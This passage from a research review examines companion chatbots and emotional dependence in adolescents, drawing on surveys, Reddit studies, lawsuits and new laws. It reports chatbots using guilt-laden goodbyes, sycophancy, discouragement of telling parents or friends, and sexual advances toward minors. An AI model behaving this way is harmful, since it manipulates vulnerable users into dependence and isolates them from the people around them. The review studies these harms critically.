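Researchers could avoid the ethical problem by recruiting teenagers who already use a companion app and giving half of them a version with one feature removed, such as the pleading farewells. No participant would then face a greater risk than before. But the researchers would need the company's cooperation, and some companies now officially exclude minors from the relevant products.

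### Which children are drawn to a warm chatbot

Kim and colleagues also compared the children who preferred each style, using standard questionnaires with a reference population average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Children who preferred the relational chatbot scored higher than those who preferred the transparent one for anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6), and their parents rated their family relationships as poorer (46.6 against 51.9). Their relationships with other children were poorer than those of children who liked both chatbots equally, but not detectably different from those of children who preferred the transparent one. There was no clear link between preference and depression, which parents reported for their children.

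The paper's title describes the relational style as especially appealing to adolescents who are "socially and emotionally vulnerable", which is a little strong. The children who preferred the relational chatbot had an almost exactly average anxiety score of 51.3. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, but there were only about 35 of them. The family scores fit the description better, since children who chose the relational chatbot were about a third of a standard deviation below average. Boys also rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did, although the girls reported more anxiety, stress and isolation, so distress can't fully explain its appeal.

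Larger surveys also show that troubled children turn to chatbots more. University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. One in five used AI for emotional needs, and these students were more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* links emotional abuse to stronger dependence on AI among adolescents, and anxiety accounts for a small part of this association.

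These surveys questioned each child once, so they can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

### Does the distress come first?

Following the same people over time can help with this. In a cross-lagged study, researchers measure two things, such as dependence (*D*) and distress (*M*), on at least two occasions. They then predict each later score from both earlier ones:

*D*₂ = *a* *D*₁ + *b* *M*₁ + error

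*M*₂ = *c* *M*₁ + *d* *D*₁ + error

The coefficient *b* shows whether, among adolescents who began equally dependent, the more distressed ones became more dependent later. The coefficient *d* shows whether, among those who began equally distressed, the more dependent ones became more distressed later.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose average age was 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Earlier depression predicted later dependence (*b* = 0.104), and so did earlier anxiety (*b* = 0.078). An adolescent whose depression score was one standard deviation higher in spring would, on average, score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn. Dependence did not detectably predict later depression or anxiety (*d* = 0.018 in both cases).

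Adolescents who used AI to avoid being alone or to escape from problems also became more dependent later, while those who used it for entertainment or information did not. This fits the adult trial in which people who discussed emotional matters came to rely more on the chatbot. But these motives describe the user rather than the app's design, and people can use the same app for different reasons.

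The scale measured dependence more directly than most surveys do. Its five items covered feeling upset when unable to use AI and trying unsuccessfully to cut down, which are close to emotional dependence and lost autonomy. Huang and colleagues' finding that the share of dependent adolescents rose from 17% to 24% is less convincing, because they classed as dependent anyone who averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). If 2 meant "disagree", a child who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have counted as dependent.

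A bigger problem is that the questionnaire defined "AI" to include chatbots, service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. The definition also named ChatGPT, but that came out only at the end of November 2022, so most answers must have concerned older technology. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. That may have been reasonable for voice assistants, but it is little reassurance about chatbot characters that recall a child's secrets and prompt her to stay in the conversation.

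Even a perfect questionnaire would leave the cause uncertain. If a girl's parents began to separate in spring, the separation could make her depressed right away and dependent on a chatbot by autumn, without the depression causing the dependence. The interval between surveys also matters, because a bad week caused by a chatbot in June would have passed by the autumn survey. With only two surveys, researchers can't properly separate changes within one child from lasting differences between children, though a third survey would help.

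In September 2026, Nagata, Hur and colleagues still called longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited" in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, and gave Huang's study as their example for anxiety and depression. They suspect that the influence runs both ways, with distress leading to use and problematic use then worsening existing difficulties.

### Following adults for a year

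Newer surveys have followed adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Participants were 18 to 90 years old at the start, with an average age of 30.

A quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but using them mainly for companionship made no detectable difference. Intensive users also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how they had first used them. This suggests that companionship can develop from heavy use, so engagement may sometimes be an early step towards attachment. These findings do not show that the users minded being without the chatbot.

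The paper's subtitle, which says that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction, overstates the evidence. Use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. The indirect link, through use at the second survey, was tiny (between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations). Zhang and colleagues also measured time spent with other people only at the second survey, together with later use and later well-being, so they can't tell which of the three changed first. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might have become unhappier and chatted more with AI.

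Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over twelve months. The results depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict weaker connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

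All three surveys lost participants, and none recorded which features people used.

| Survey | Participants | Stayed to the end | What it measured about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Adolescents, average age 13 | 3,843 of 5,057 (76%) | Dependence on any kind of AI, and motives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adults aged 18 to 90 | 439 of 1,182 (37%) | Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure |
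| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four countries | 979 of 2,149 (46%) | Social use of chatbots |

(The figures for Folk and Dunn come from PsyPost's *turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, and count people who completed all four surveys.)

Drop-out biases results most when it is related to what the researchers are studying. In Zhang's survey, heavier users and happier people were both less likely to return. If happy heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the remaining heavy users would be less happy than heavy users in general. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they accept that this can't remove bias from things they did not observe. The problem is somewhat smaller because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the website that had recruited them, and many of them probably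 left for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

A more basic limitation for testing Fogg's list is that the surveys lack information on features, so we can't tell from them whether people who had notifications switched on, or who had designed their own character, became more dependent than others. A few extra questions would have let researchers at least test for a correlation. Researchers would also need to agree on what they mean by dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found that scales with similar names measured different things, from loss of control to handing over one's thinking. Twenty-two of the publications reported first-hand evidence on causes, links or effects, and Yan rated none of them as strong causal evidence.

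In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a three-wave study, students who were more "dependent" on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was in turn linked to less anxiety. The word "dependent" can be misleading here, because the scale included worries about competition and about being replaced. It may have picked out students who were busy with their work.

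### Can adult results stand in for minors?

Nearly all the evidence on particular features comes from adults. Neugnot-Cerioli, whose synthesis draws on published research and consultations with experts and companies, warns that adult findings on loneliness and dependence "do not automatically generalize to adolescents". She thinks adolescents are probably at greater risk. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before those that support impulse control and planning, and adolescents are especially sensitive to approval and belonging. They may therefore find it harder than adults do to close an app that has just told them it is lonely.

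Adolescents also learn to manage relationships by having them, including the arguments. In Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the psychologist Thao Ha calls teenagers' moments of social connection "little building blocks". If a chatbot that never disagrees replaces some of these moments, a teenager might miss practice that an adult has already had. This is a reason to expect the same amount of use to harm teenagers more than adults, but not a reason to expect teenagers to become more dependent.

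Both arguments are plausible, but they rest mostly on research about brains and friendships, with little direct evidence about companion chatbots. Ha and Kim both contributed to Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis, so these sources are less independent than they look. Some teenagers may also be better protected than adults, because most teenagers see other people their age at school every day, while an adult who lives alone may not.

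It is reasonable to expect social cues to affect minors in the same direction as adults. Adults in Kirk's trial saw the warmer models as more of a friend, and Kim's children felt closer to the warmer chatbot. Nagata and colleagues also cite evidence that minors respond to what artificial characters say. In one experiment, adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them to, and fewer when it discouraged them.

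The size of an effect and the most effective dose are much less likely to carry over from adults to children. Adults became less attached at the highest setting of warmth, possibly because they distrusted an effusive machine. Kim's relational chatbot is also effusive ("I've got your back no matter what happens"), yet the children rated its likeability 4.38 out of 5. Children may be slower than adults to become sceptical, though these children had only a few lines to judge by.

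Findings of no effect in adults call for the most caution when applied to minors. A chatbot's memory did little to make it harder for adults to give up, but a group more sensitive to feeling known could respond differently. For the same reason, the adult trials that found no change in well-being can't rule out harm to a 12-year-old.

Within Kim's sample, younger children trusted the relational chatbot only slightly more (r = −0.15) and did not see it as more human-like. An age range of 11 to 15 is too narrow to show much about how adults would differ. The parents also read the two transcripts and rated both chatbots on the same qualities, but Kim and colleagues analysed only the children's ratings. Comparing the two sets would be an easy first test of whether children respond more strongly than adults to the same words.

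## Teenagers' own accounts and the court cases

The children in Kim's experiment judged a chatbot from a few lines of somebody else's conversation. Teenagers who have used one for months know more about what keeps them using it, and some write about it on Reddit. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have also told courts which features they think caused the harm. Unlike nearly all the experiments, these accounts concern minors and products on the market, but people mostly wrote them because something had gone wrong.

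### 318 posts about Character.AI

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched the main Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from someone aged 13 to 17, which left 497. On a sample of 100 posts, the model's classifications agreed fairly well with a researcher's (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A manual check reduced the 497 posts to 318, from 291 accounts.

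One researcher coded the posts for Griffiths's six signs of addiction and discussed the codes with the team. A post could receive several codes, and the published counts are by code rather than by sign. The last column below therefore gives a range for each sign, from the count for its most common code to the sum of the counts for all its codes.

| Sign | Most common code | Posts with that code | Posts with any code for the sign |
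|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustrated about their own use | 60 (19%) | 60 to 171 |
| Salience | Attached to the characters | 43 (14%) | 43 to 144 |
| Withdrawal | Upset by updates to the site | 22 (7%) | 22 to 33 |
| Relapse | Quit, then came back | 15 (5%) | 15 |
| Tolerance | Began innocently, then grew | 13 (4%) | 13 to 18 |
| Mood change | Used it to feel better | 13 (4%) | 13 |

Conflict, the most common sign, bears directly on autonomy. One teenager spent breaks and lunch on the app, had skipped classes for it, and asked the forum how to stop. Another kept deleting the app and reinstalling it whenever they felt low. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Namvarpour says such patterns suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use", which seems right for these teenagers.

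But Griffiths requires all six signs in the same person, and the researchers found them across 318 posts without reporting how many posts showed all six. Some codes also fit their signs loosely. A teenager can be annoyed by an update without suffering withdrawal, and only five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting. Mood change is probably more common than the table shows, because the researchers coded 39 posts about using the app to cope as reasons for starting.

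The reasons teenagers gave were mostly emotional. Coping came up in 39 posts, loneliness in 24 and support for mental health in 13, compared with 10 for creative writing and 8 for entertainment. One teenager built a character to serve as a father. Namvarpour and colleagues see this imbalance as a challenge to the idea that these chatbots are just entertainment. The imbalance is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least 70% of the posts gave none of these reasons, and a search for words like "addict" would miss most teenagers who write stories with a character and have no trouble stopping.

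The posts give less information about what helps people stop. Forty described realising that the habit was harmful and 36 asked for advice on quitting, but neither shows that the teenager had stopped. Eighteen teenagers used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities. Another 17 quit because new content filters had made the characters dull; one quit when the filters began blocking hugs. The researchers consider this a poor way to quit because the need that drew the teenager to the app remains. They may be right, but a duller product might also help someone who has been trying to quit for months.

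### CARE, a design proposal

Namvarpour and colleagues turn these findings into four design principles with the acronym CARE.

- Comprehensive needs: expect users to come for comfort as well as fun, and involve teenagers and mental health professionals in testing.
- Attachment-awareness: don't assume that a user has supportive parents or friends, and don't answer an attempt at closeness with a stock refusal.
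- Respectful empathy: be supportive while staying honest that the chatbot is not human.
- Ease of exit: let conversations reach a natural end, save the user's place, and offer usage tracking and limits that the user sets.

Designing for ease of exit uses two of Fogg's tools to benefit the user. Usage tracking is a form of self-monitoring, and a casual remark that encourages a teenager to see a friend is a form of suggestion. Respectful empathy calls for a warm but candid chatbot, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

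Nobody has yet tested whether CARE reduces dependence. The case for saving the user's place comes from video games, where players found stopping less frustrating if they could save first. Saving a scene with a companion chatbot might also make it easier to stop for the night, but it might make staying away the next day harder.

### Memory, role-play and control of the character

In September 2026 Namvarpour and colleagues published a much larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keyword searches and a language model to select posts probably written by teenagers, based on stated ages or clues such as mentions of exams or parents. The model then extracted 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts, software grouped similar passages, and two researchers sorted the results into 53 topics under seven themes.

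In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as written by teenagers matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. The researchers had also instructed it to look especially for dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. The number of posts under a theme therefore does not show how common the experience is.

Memory mattered most to users when it failed. Users kept reminding characters of forgotten details, and some recognised a companion by its wording and favourite emojis. When an update changed these, one user felt that the character had died. This is compatible with the small effect of memory in Kirk's trial, because many of these users had lost a history they had built themselves.

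Role-play gave some teenagers an indirect way to talk about painful things. One found it easier to write panic into a scene than to explain it to anyone, and another practised romantic conversations before telling a crush how they felt. But one user sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in real life or in a chat, and others noticed themselves becoming more like the characters they played. Chatbots also departed from the roles users had given them. One set up as a parent kept turning the relationship sexual, and another continued its advances after the user said they were underage.

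Some chatbots acted upset when users said they would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. De Freitas's team suspected that guilt requires a longer relationship than their experiment allowed, and this account is consistent with that, though one account can't confirm it.

The company controls whether the character continues to exist. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. Some copied their conversations to new accounts, and one built a replacement for the platform with an AI coding tool. None of this requires a persuasive message from the app, and a user who cannot take a character elsewhere has a reason to accept a price rise even without one.

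Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model. It would control which memories reach the model and check each reply before the user sees it. Users could inspect, correct, delete or export what the companion remembers, pause without losing anything, and keep chosen memories when they move to another model. The checks could flag farewells that use guilt or say the chatbot will suffer. Nora could delete the note about her maths test, and she might never see Wren's remark about being lonely.

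The harness is only a proposed design, and its proposers admit that owning a companion's memories could deepen attachment as well as strengthen autonomy. They suggest trials that compare user-controlled with company-controlled memory, and farewells that put emotional pressure on the user with neutral ones. Exporting memories may also help less than expected, since one user thought that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion.

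### The lawsuits as case reports

Like a medical case report, a lawsuit describes one person in detail without a comparison group, but the plaintiff's lawyer, unlike a doctor, is trying to win a case.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports that she blamed a companion designed mainly for sexual role-play that posed as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. Her lawyers also stressed that the app had few, if any, ways to protect him or alert an adult.

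Character.AI said it aimed to be "engaging and safe" and pointed to a model made for teenagers, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. It also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed. The decision did not settle whether the allegations were true.

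No trial tested the allegations. A filing of 7 January 2026 shows that Garcia reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October, Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) described the case as settled. Character.AI had just filed for bankruptcy protection, citing "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". It is still operating while it looks for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*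 (2026).

#### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide while drawing him away from his family. Their list of features is the most specific in any of these cases. *The Dark Side of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quotes them as blaming persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement" and round-the-clock availability. They say OpenAI intended these features to foster psychological dependency.

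It is fairly easy to check whether ChatGPT had a memory and imitated empathy, but the Raines also have to show what OpenAI intended and that these features contributed to Adam's death. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT kept asking Adam follow-up questions even as the self-harm warnings on his account increased tenfold. If the records confirm this, it would be strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that the questions made him dependent. The organisation advised the Raines' lawyers, so it is not an independent source.

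The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. No court appears to have decided yet whether the design caused Adam's death. Many of the suits filed against OpenAI by Tech Justice Law, one of the Raines' legal teams, are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) reported that families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco.

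#### The states

On 14 October 2026 eight states (Nebraska, Iowa, Kansas, Arkansas, West Virginia, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) each sued OpenAI through their attorneys general. They mainly allege that it misled the public about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents or friends (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

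The states share the same lawyers, and large passages of the eight suits are identical, so the suits are not eight separate findings. The states could also win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without proving that any feature makes a teenager dependent.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state alleges users can easily bypass the safeguards in the teen version of ChatGPT, and that this version did not alert parents to risky topics such as self-harm. Oregon's attorney general said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit.

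OpenAI did not immediately comment on Oregon's suit. It responded to the earlier suits by citing parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. All nine suits are weeks old, and their allegations have not been proven.

### When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, notes that users could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, some minors still got in. The Drexel researchers cite reports that other teenagers were confused and distressed when they lost access, and warnings from experts that a sudden cut-off could harm those who relied on a character every day.

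The September 2026 study includes several reactions to age restrictions on companion apps. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health but that, as a minor, they could no longer use it. Others favoured a narrower rule that blocked sexual content but still allowed comfort and creative writing. One stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan.

No published study appears to have measured the same teenagers' dependence before and after the ban. That is a missed opportunity, because the company removed open-ended chat for many minors at once, which no ethics committee would have let researchers do. Researchers could have compared 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds who had used the app equally, asking both groups about distress, sleep and time with friends over the following weeks. False ages would have made the comparison less reliable, and it could not have shown which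 feature had made teenagers dependent, because the ban removed open-ended chat altogether.

### The features they name and Fogg's principles

| Feature | In teenagers' posts | In the lawsuits | Nearest idea in Fogg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Comfort when nobody else was free | Raine | Reduction |
| Memory | Distress when a character forgets or changes | Raine | Tailoring |
| Agreement | Talking without fear of judgement | Raine, the states | Praise and similarity, in part |
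| Apparent feelings | Guilt about leaving | Raine, the states | Psychological cues |
| Posing as a parent, partner or therapist | Replacing someone missing | Garcia | Social roles |
| Role-play | Stories that are hard to put down | Garcia (sexual role-play) | The computer as a medium |
| Follow-up questions | No theme of their own | Raine | Tunnelling, loosely |
| Discouraging other relationships | Mostly the user's own preference for the chatbot | Raine, Arizona | None |
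| Company control of the character | Grief, and subscriptions kept out of fear | Not a main allegation | None |

Fogg's social cues and tailoring cover much of this list. Role-play fits his idea of the computer as a medium better than it fits any of his seven tools. HIV Roulette also let people try out choices safely, but they did not return to the same character every night.

Tunnelling, suggestion and social facilitation hardly appear. The closest example of suggestion is the chatbot that seems upset when a user says goodbye. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes young people sharing characters and funny conversations on TikTok, which may be social facilitation, but outside the app. The same study mentions that new characters emailed users to draw them back, yet the codebook for the 318 posts has no code for emails, notifications or rewards. This doesn't show that such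 features are harmless, because a teenager may remember a character's kindness and forget the email that reopened the conversation, and the researchers did not set out to ask which features kept people on the app.

### Who posts and who sues

The teenagers' accounts and the court cases both come from people selected by outcome. The Drexel team searched for teenagers who wrote about attachment or quitting, so the sample includes few users without a problem and few who have one but haven't noticed it or don't want to discuss it. Lawyers bring the gravest cases, and they also have a reason to blame design in particular, because the Raines' claims include strict product liability for a design defect.

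Reddit posts and complaints describe dependent teenagers but leave out those who are not dependent, so they cannot be used to measure a feature's effect. Suppose 80 of 100 dependent teenagers say that their character remembered personal details. If 800 of 1,000 teenagers who are not dependent had characters that did the same, memory is equally common in both groups and gives no sign of increasing the risk. If only 200 of the 1,000 had such characters, memory would be strongly associated with dependence, though this would not prove that it causes dependence.

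The agreement between teenagers' accounts and the court cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly every companion chatbot has constant availability, memory and human-like talk, so almost anyone describing a bad experience could mention them. Teenagers and lawyers may also have picked up the same vocabulary from news coverage.

The accounts are better evidence that certain experiences occur than of how common they are. Some minors try to quit and fail, and some grieve for a character that an update has changed. A fifteen-minute experiment could not have revealed either. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to recruit teenagers before anyone knew who would become dependent, record which features each of them encountered, and include those who lost interest after a week.

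## How laws name the features

American states are passing chatbot laws without waiting for a study that follows teenagers from before any of them become dependent. They considered nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Several of the new laws list things a chatbot must not do with a minor. Apart from the items on suicide, drugs and sex, the lists show which features legislators believe make young people dependent.

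### Six laws and when they apply

- California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* makes companies remind users they know to be minors to take a break.
- Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors and gives eight examples.
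- Oregon enacted SB 1546 a week later, and BillTrack50 (2026) gives the same effective date. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.
- China's rules on human-like AI services came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction.
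- California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) delays its main duties until 1 July 2027.
- New York's governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

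As of early December 2026, only SB 243 and the Chinese rules are in force, so there is no evidence yet of what effect the other four have. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the break reminder, and does not delay the deletion until its replacement duties start. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after signing, but the replacement duties start six months later. California may therefore require no break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, which looks like an oversight.

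### Sorting the provisions

| Kind | What the provision covers | Defining words | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Break reminders | "at least every three hours" | SB 243; Oregon sets the same interval |
| Fixed feature | Rewards | "either on a variable schedule or otherwise" | Oregon |
| Fixed feature | Notifications | "Disable push notifications" | SB 1119, by default |
| Fixed feature | Time limits | One hour per session, two hours a day | SB 1119, by default |
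| Fixed feature | Memory | "Disable persistent conversational memory" | SB 1119, by default |
| Generated reply | Claiming humanity or feelings | "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" | SB 1119; similar bans in New York and, more narrowly, Oregon and Washington |
| Generated reply | Pleading at a goodbye | "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" | Washington; Oregon is similar |
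| Generated reply | Discouraging breaks | "suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | SB 1119; Washington is similar |
| Generated reply | Isolation and secrecy | "encouragement to maintain secrecy" | New York; similar bans in Washington and, in part, SB 1119 |
| Effect | A continuing bond | "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" | Washington |
| Effect | Psychological harm | "severe and reasonably foreseeable" | SB 1119 |
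| Effect | Deception | "capacity or tendency to deceive" | New York |
| Effect | Overuse | "limit excessive use" | China, as summarised by Xinhua (2026) |

Oregon's rule on rewards comes closest to Fogg's list. It covers "a system of rewards or affirmations with the purpose of reinforcing behavior", which is close to a definition of conditioning. A year earlier, California considered a similar rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, one version of the bill would have stopped chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals", but the final law omits this rule. Oregon's wording would cover the 20 gems Nora collected for her twelfth day in a row, and "affirmations" probably extends it to generated praise.

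Under SB 1119, only a parent can change the defaults, which stay on if no parent's account is linked to the child's. From age 16, a child may continue a stored conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. New York instead bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in a previous session or more than twelve hours earlier, so Wren probably couldn't have opened the evening by asking about the maths test.

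New York also bars replies that suggest the chatbot is a human character or has a personal relationship with the user. Read literally, this ban rules out almost any companion character for minors, including one a teenager uses only to write stories.

Of the four American laws passed in 2026, only Washington's names a user's emotional dependence, in an example about replies "designed to promote" isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot. Oregon's law uses the words "emotional dependence on the user" to describe a chatbot pretending to depend on the user. California's definition of a dark pattern covers a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", but the ban applies only to the screens for safety settings and parental controls, not to what the chatbot writes.

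### What drafting by effect gains and costs

A list of forbidden replies works only if legislators can foresee what a chatbot will write. Washington and Oregon both ban chatbots from simulating loneliness when a user says goodbye, which covers Wren's "It gets lonely here." But Wren's next line, about a lamp in the lighthouse, arouses curiosity rather than guilt. Neither state's rule on goodbyes mentions curiosity, although replies hinting at something more kept adults chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues.

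Washington's law may still cover the lighthouse example. The eight techniques it lists are only examples, and the general ban covers any technique that causes the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". This wording suits generated replies because it applies whether or not a designer wrote or anticipated them. A company could also break the rule if its chatbot learned the tactic in training.

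But the same wording leaves companies unsure what is legal. They can't tell, for example, whether it forbids "I'm always here for you". A cautious company might remove all warmth, including replies that encourage a child to talk to her parents. Violations are also hard to prove. The state could show that a hint kept people chatting for another minute, but that doesn't necessarily mean the hint prolonged the relationship. To prove that it did, the state might need to compare the chatbot with a version that never used the technique.

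What a state must prove about a chatbot's flattery depends on how its law is worded. New York bans replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", so a transcript might be enough to prove a violation. California bans praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so someone must judge what the child had done to earn it. Washington's example is excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so the state would probably also need the company's documents. Washington's wording raises Fogg's problem of intention again. If a company had chosen its training rewards to lengthen conversations, as Chai did, that choice would be useful evidence of purpose even though nobody had written the praise.

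The laws also differ in how they treat occasional failures. Washington, Oregon and California generally require "reasonable measures" against the forbidden replies, which allows for occasional unexpected output. New York defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. On a strict reading, a chatbot that claimed to be alive once in 10,000 conversations would break the law. A company could argue that one stray reply is not a "design feature", and a court or the attorney general will have to settle that question.

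New York can prove deception without finding a child who was deceived. It only has to show that a chatbot's replies have the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors." A similar rule for dependence would cover designs that tend to make vulnerable children dependent. Regulators could then rely on trials and simulated users instead of proving what happened to one child, though they would still need a trial that measured dependence.

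The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have applied a broader test, keeping companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. The governor vetoed it. A company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that a language model is incapable of producing one, so the bill could have worked much like a ban.

SB 1119 instead requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to reduce the risks they find. This partly deals with products that change while their screens stay the same. Audits of this work start by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably leaves out most specialised companion apps. A child can also sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A teenager who keeps deleting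 and reinstalling an app might not meet that standard.

China's rules include specific requirements on emotional dependency and addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but they have drawn similar complaints about uncertainty. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the central definitions need work and that it is unclear which companies have which duties. They recommend testing for risk before release and listing examples alongside the general definition, much as Washington lists techniques.

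### Which chatbots should the laws cover?

Oregon defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Because the definition requires all three, a company might escape the law by removing one. Washington's law covers human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, unless it is limited to purposes such as customer service and can't discuss anything else.

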